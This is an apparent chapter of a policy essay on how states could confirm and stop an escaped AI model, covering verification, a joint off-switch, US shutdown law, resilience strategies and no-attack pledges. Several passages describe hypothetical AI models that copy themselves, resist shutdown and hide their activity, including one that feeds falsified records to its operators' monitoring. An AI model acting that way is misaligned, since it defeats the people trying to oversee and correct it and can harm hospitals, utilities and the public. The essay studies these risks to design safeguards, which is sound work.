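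In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, tells this story as a warning to anyone who hopes to verify limits on AI. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which tremors to investigate. Three visits would find at least one test 28% of the time, and seven would do so 55% of the time. A seismologist could calculate those figures but couldn't say which was good enough. The two governments also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

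Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists who have explained why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's facilities to know whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if

least access that would reassure A ≤ most access that B can safely give

The problem is worst when A can't see enough from outside and the facilities it wants to enter are used for both permitted and forbidden work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets.

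Daley places AI computing somewhere between the two. A data center is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve researchers, customers, spies and soldiers. To check how B was using its chips, inspectors might ask how many it had, how it had connected them and how busy they were. From the answers, they could work out how fast B could expand its computing, where the bottlenecks were and which buildings did military work. This would be close to giving A a target list, since an inspector who confirmed that a model was in a particular building would also be telling A which building to disable.

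Daley works through a demanding example in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Special hardware might use cryptography to prove how much computing a run had used without revealing how the training worked. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping anyone's AI.

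Even this could start a cycle in which B fears spying and shares less, so A becomes less certain that B is complying. Opponents in A's legislature then cite the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make B more afraid of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an AI that can find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and A could store the reports until it had a better AI to analyze them.

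Daley's main remedy is "filterability," which means designing the monitoring to confirm compliance and reveal as little else as possible. B could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of extra information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody knows whether the approach would work against a determined government. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop without stopping it.

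This kind of monitoring would help only indirectly with an escaped model. It detects large training runs, which an escaped model no longer needs, so A could have perfect records of every run in B and still not know whether a model had escaped. But monitoring would give B the baseline it needs to check a matching pause in A. B's records might also show that nothing unusual had happened before the takedown, which would make a false claim of an escape harder to sustain.

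Some critics reject the comparison with arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defense think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that methods for counting and capping weapons were never designed for it. This is a strong objection to a cap on AI but a weaker one to an agreement about warnings and emergencies, which needn't limit how much AI either side has. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that the talks could drift toward enforceable limits, which rivals could use to catch up. A government with that view might accept a phone line and refuse everything else in this section, including any rule that let another state disable its computers.

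Daley also concedes that monitoring requires a shared interest in avoiding surprises. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead gains little from warning its rival. So the agreement would be hardest to reach late in the race, when A and B would be most afraid of each other.

### A panel to judge the emergency

If A and B can't agree on whether the model has escaped, they could let a neutral technical body decide. In Daley's example, a jointly run secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and asks for access if something looks wrong. A similar body could judge emergencies if its experts already had security clearances and knew B's systems.

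It should probably answer only narrow factual questions, such as whether the model is running outside its permitted computers and whether its operators can stop it. Engineers with access can investigate these within hours, whereas investigating A's motive might take them years.

In the earlier calculation about false alarms, about one alarm in six was real. Suppose the panel confirms 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from about 17% to 78% if the panel confirms it, and falls to about 2% if the panel doesn't. A panel this accurate could prevent most mistaken attacks and give B a much better reason to hold back after a justified one.

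The experts would depend on B for access, though, and B might refuse. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to treat a refusal. If it counted as proof of an emergency, A could demand entry to B's most secret building and attack when B said no, but if it counted for nothing, B could hide an escape by refusing entry. As a compromise, the agreement could let the experts examine computers outside the center and treat a refusal as one piece of evidence.

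Finding neutral experts would also be difficult, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for American or Chinese companies. A panel with three members from each side might split evenly every time. Experts from other countries could break the tie, but they would need to see secrets from both sides. Daley suggests a panel that both governments trust, which would publish its conclusions but keep its methods secret.

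That kind of trust takes practice. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and governments later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is developing too fast for two decades of testing, so Daley would start with short tests, run jointly or in parallel in each country. The experts could stage a mock escape, time how long they took to confirm it, and find out which records were missing.

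The panel might still be too slow, or wrong. If it needed three days and the model was spreading, A might act before it reached a finding. If the panel found no emergency and A attacked anyway, A would look much worse than if there had been no panel. Israel had this problem after Osirak, when the Security Council pointed to inspections that had found nothing wrong. A government that trusted its own intelligence more than any panel might prefer not to create one.

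### A switch with two keys

A and B could also build a joint off-switch that works only if both consent. In the example, B denies the escape, so it wouldn't consent. If B believed A, it could shut down its own center without a joint switch.

The switch would be useful in a narrower set of cases. B's leaders might want to stop the model but find that the usual controls no longer worked. Copies might be running in both countries, so that neither country could stop all of them by itself. B might also want to prove to A that it had stopped the model.

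A switch that halts comparable centers in both states could also persuade a government that doubts the emergency is real. Suppose B puts the chance of a real escape at 20% and expects to lose 100 units if nobody stops it. Stopping the model in time is then worth 20 units to B. If halting only its own center for ten days would lose B 30 units, mostly because A would pull ahead, B refuses. If the switch also halts a comparable center in A and reduces that loss to 5, B does better to consent. B doesn't have to trust A's motive, because A gains very little from the stop.

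B's consent might come too late. If the number of copies doubled every four hours, there would be 64 times as many after a cabinet had argued for a day, but only about 1.4 times as many if officials who already had the authority to decide took two hours. B's government could give a duty officer that authority, but few governments would let an officer shut down their largest data center on a rival's word. The agreement could instead treat silence as consent after six hours, but then a saboteur would only have to keep B from answering.

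Criminals, terrorists or a third state could try to take control of the switch and halt the most advanced AI in two countries at once. A model resisting shutdown might try to disable it. Requiring two keys protects against misuse but makes failure more likely. If each key has a 90% chance of working when needed, both work 81% of the time. If an intruder has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.25%. But if A and B use the same equipment, one flaw could expose both keys, and the chance of stealing both could be close to 5%.

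B's generals would also object that if A ever learned to work both keys, it could use the switch for a disarming strike, especially if the data center also handled military logistics. B would probably allow the switch only in data centers it could do without, and the escaped model might be running in one without the switch.

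## Can states avoid disabling each other's systems?

A has no need to disable B's largest data center if B stops the dangerous model itself. If B can also show that it has stopped the model, a government that only wanted to slow B down loses its excuse for disabling the data center.

B can reasonably act on weaker evidence than A, because B does much less harm if it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a real escape would do 100 units of harm. If halting its own center needlessly for a day would do 1 unit, B should halt the center whenever it puts the chance of a real escape above about 1%. If a needless attack by A would do 50 units, A should wait until it puts the chance above about 33%. So if both have the same evidence, B should act long before A has good reason to. If A has evidence that B lacks, A should usually start by sharing it.

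B would have to show that the model has stopped running in the center, which inspectors could check fairly easily. It would also have to show that no copies are running elsewhere. B can't prove that, but it can hand over the model's records and help other countries search for copies.

A shutdown also wouldn't reassure a government that fears B's lead, because the rest of B's program would continue. But if A attacked anyway, B would have little doubt that the motive was sabotage. If a saboteur is ten times as likely as a sincere state to attack after a verified shutdown, B's estimate of the chance that A is sincere falls from 10% to about 1%.

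### Could American authorities pull the plug?

All of this depends on whether B can stop its own model quickly. Colgan and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They treat a power cut as the last of six steps:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
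|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | The data center's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, and a court order takes time |
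| Force networks to disconnect the building | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed route is a problem |
| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the computers the AI is using, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

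Some future data centers won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt, gas-powered center in West Texas that would run entirely off the grid. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computing capacity. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It gives the firm falsified records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't help because it has no control over the adapted version.

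If B were the United States, A could cite this paper in a plea of necessity to argue that waiting for the American government to act was pointless. But the paper supports that argument less than it seems to, because its scenario involves a moderately dangerous system, which would hardly justify attacking another country. The scenario uses such a system because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. If the system were dangerous enough to justify an attack, American officials would probably cut its power without waiting for the courts.

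The paper also covers only American law and electricity. Beijing would probably face fewer legal obstacles to closing a Chinese data center, though it might have just as much trouble finding the model or dealing with backup power.

The US government has other ways to take a model out of use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Such a restriction wouldn't stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere, but it might be enough for one still running on its developer's computers.

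Developers could act faster than any government. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Some automatic shutdowns will be false alarms, but those should be tolerable if the company loses only a day's work.

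### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a loss of control. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

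The bill's procedure is close to what A would want from B. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or other means. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. Defying it could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

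The bill requires a report to Congress but none to foreign governments, and it exempts companies' nonpublic information from disclosure laws. Washington would have to decide separately what to show Beijing, and would be wise to do so before an emergency, because a shutdown that Beijing can't verify may not prevent an attack.

The bill would also miss some important cases. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is longer than the whole outage in the example of A and B. The bill covers only systems that used more than $100 million of computing in development and whose operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably fall below that threshold.

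Incidents during structured testing don't count either, so the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it.

The *Washington Examiner* op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes AI kill switches altogether. A foreign saboteur could try to use the switch, and B would then have to work out whether its own officials, an intruder or the AI had caused the outage. That danger is a good reason to protect the switch very carefully, but B would still be safer with one than without one.

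### Pledges and resilience

Even if every host could shut down its own models, states might still attack because they fear a rival's lead. In early 2026, Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium, a four-part alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The United States and China would start by formally promising not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr grants that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but thinks the promises could lead to further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

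The second part is better intelligence about rivals' progress, early signs of a loss of control, and who is behind an attack. This would help A avoid a mistake, but more reports aren't always more accurate. The false report about a Chinese ship that Biddle describes was an intelligence report.

The third part is continued investment, so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind and do something desperate. Mazarr gives the most weight to the fourth, resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during cyberattacks and other disruptions.

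Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward, because the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike. Similarly, if B's AI program could survive an attack, B would have time to find out why A had acted.

The plan depends heavily on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Mazarr concedes that leaders might behave differently if they faced a single, profound threshold. Mazarr's other forecast, of a long chain of AI incidents possibly starting within months, has held up well since the break-ins of that summer.

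In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson, another RAND researcher, also expects frequent accidents. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. A country that manages these "normal AI accidents" well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first. For example, a leader that gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents does worse than a follower that gains 80 and loses 10. B would then have a selfish reason to get good at shutting down its own models, even in a race.

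Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, also relies on resilience, but adds ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They don't intend the strategy to win the race or slow it down.

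Mazarr's pledges require China's cooperation, but the United States could carry out most of AGI Rideout alone. AGI Rideout also depends less on gradual progress, although a sudden leap could still leave the United States without an effective countermeasure.

If A could counter whatever weapons B developed, it would have less reason to sabotage B's program. These countermeasures would do little against an escaped model, except where they also protected A's own networks. B might also see some of them as preparation for an attack.

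### Protecting the program, and the runaway model

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable enough for rivals to sabotage them, but both RAND strategies would make sabotage harder. If B followed Mazarr's advice, A might be unable to stop B's program, but A might also be unable to stop a model that had escaped inside that program.

Spreading the program over many sites could make it harder for B's own officials to stop the model too. Suppose they have a 95% chance of stopping it at any one site, and the outcome at one site doesn't affect the others. If the model is running at ten sites, they have only about a 60% chance of stopping it at all of them.

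MAIM's supporters can fairly reply that someone must be able to stop a dangerous model when its host country can't or won't. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, and feed false information to their monitors. A foreign government with its own sources might be harder to fool. If every country makes its AI program impossible to attack from outside, there may be no one else who can stop a model when its host fails to.

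Supporters of resilience can reasonably reply that B can protect a data center from A and still shut it down itself. Nuclear power plants have guards and thick walls, and their operators can still stop the reactor within seconds. A government that doesn't fear a foreign attack also has less reason to hide an AI's escape, so it may ask for help while the problem is still small.

Resilience seems the better policy if B has a shutdown system that works even when the model tries to prevent shutdown. Hiding and dispersing the program without such a system would be reckless, so B should build and test it first.

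Resilience in the rest of society is much less controversial, because it doesn't make AI data centers any harder to disable. If A's hospitals and power companies can withstand an attack by B's model, A can wait another day for B to stop it.

### Should a no-attack pledge have an exception?

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The agreement makes no exception for emergencies. But neither country is likely to need to bomb the other's reactor to save itself, whereas A might need to stop B's model.

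If a pledge not to attack AI programs had an emergency exception, a saboteur could falsely invoke it. Without the exception, a government facing a real emergency would have to break the pledge or let a dangerous model spread.

The best argument for an exception is that no government would keep a promise it thought would get its people killed. If A is going to act anyway, both sides are better off with written conditions that B can check.

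The best argument against an emergency exception to the pledge is that a sincere government could still break it without one, but would face lost trust and sanctions that might deter a saboteur. Those consequences would then work like the costly signals described earlier. Afterward, B might forgive A without having given other states permission to act as A did.

As with those signals, the penalty for breaking the pledge has to be high enough to deter a saboteur but low enough that a state sincerely responding to an emergency will still disable the model. Even a justified breach might end the pledge, leaving both countries less safe the next time.

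A compromise could forbid missile strikes without exception and allow a brief, reversible outage only after B has had a fixed time to stop the model and show that it has stopped. A saboteur could still exploit a real escape, but it would gain less from a short outage than from a destroyed building. If B had agreed in advance to a joint off-switch, using the switch wouldn't break the pledge.

MAIM's supporters would object that banning missile strikes removes a state's last resort, and that is a loss if cyberattacks can't stop a hardened project. But a missile strike is the action B would be most likely to mistake for the start of a war.

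### What each option assumes

The options depend on different assumptions, roughly as follows:

| Option | Speed of AI progress | Odds of losing control | Host's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the host | Slow enough for the host to notice and act | Can be high, if models stay within the host's reach | Must be high |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Gradual and uneven | Many incidents, but society can withstand most of them | Must be fairly high |
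| AGI Rideout | Any, though a sudden leap could defeat the countermeasures | Low, or limited to incidents that society can withstand | Must be fairly high, since outsiders may not be able to help |
| MAIM | Fast enough for a lead to be decisive, but slow enough for rivals to intervene | Can be low, since fear of dominance is enough | Can be low, if outsiders can stop the project |

The host's competence may matter most in deciding whether to keep the option of a foreign takedown. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a dangerous model escapes in B, and that B stops it with probability h. If B fails, a policy of foreign takedowns gives a 40% chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm. But the policy also creates a 1% yearly chance of a mistaken attack that does 300 units of harm. Leaving aside any effect on deterrence, the policy is worthwhile only if

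0.02 × (1 − h) × 0.4 × 1,000 > 0.01 × 300

This is true when h is below about 63%, so a foreign takedown policy does more harm than good if B can stop about two escapes in three. If escapes are five times as likely, the policy does more harm than good only if B can stop more than about 93% of them. People who disagree about foreign takedowns may simply disagree about how often models will escape and how well governments will respond.

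Faster progress could weaken the case for foreign takedowns. If a model spreads very quickly, outsiders' chance of stopping it might fall from 40% to 10%. With the original 2% risk of an escape, the policy would then do more harm than good even if B never stopped a model itself. Faster progress could also make B's lead more frightening and give A a stronger reason for sabotage. Earlier red lines, which Abecassis favors, would give everyone more time, but states would have to agree to them before the danger was obvious.

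B can improve its own shutdown system without waiting for any of these agreements. In the example, raising its chance of stopping an escape from 50% to 80% would cut the yearly risk of an escape it can't stop from 1% to 0.4%. A would benefit too, so it would have good reason to share its testing methods and help B practice shutdowns, even while the two countries compete.
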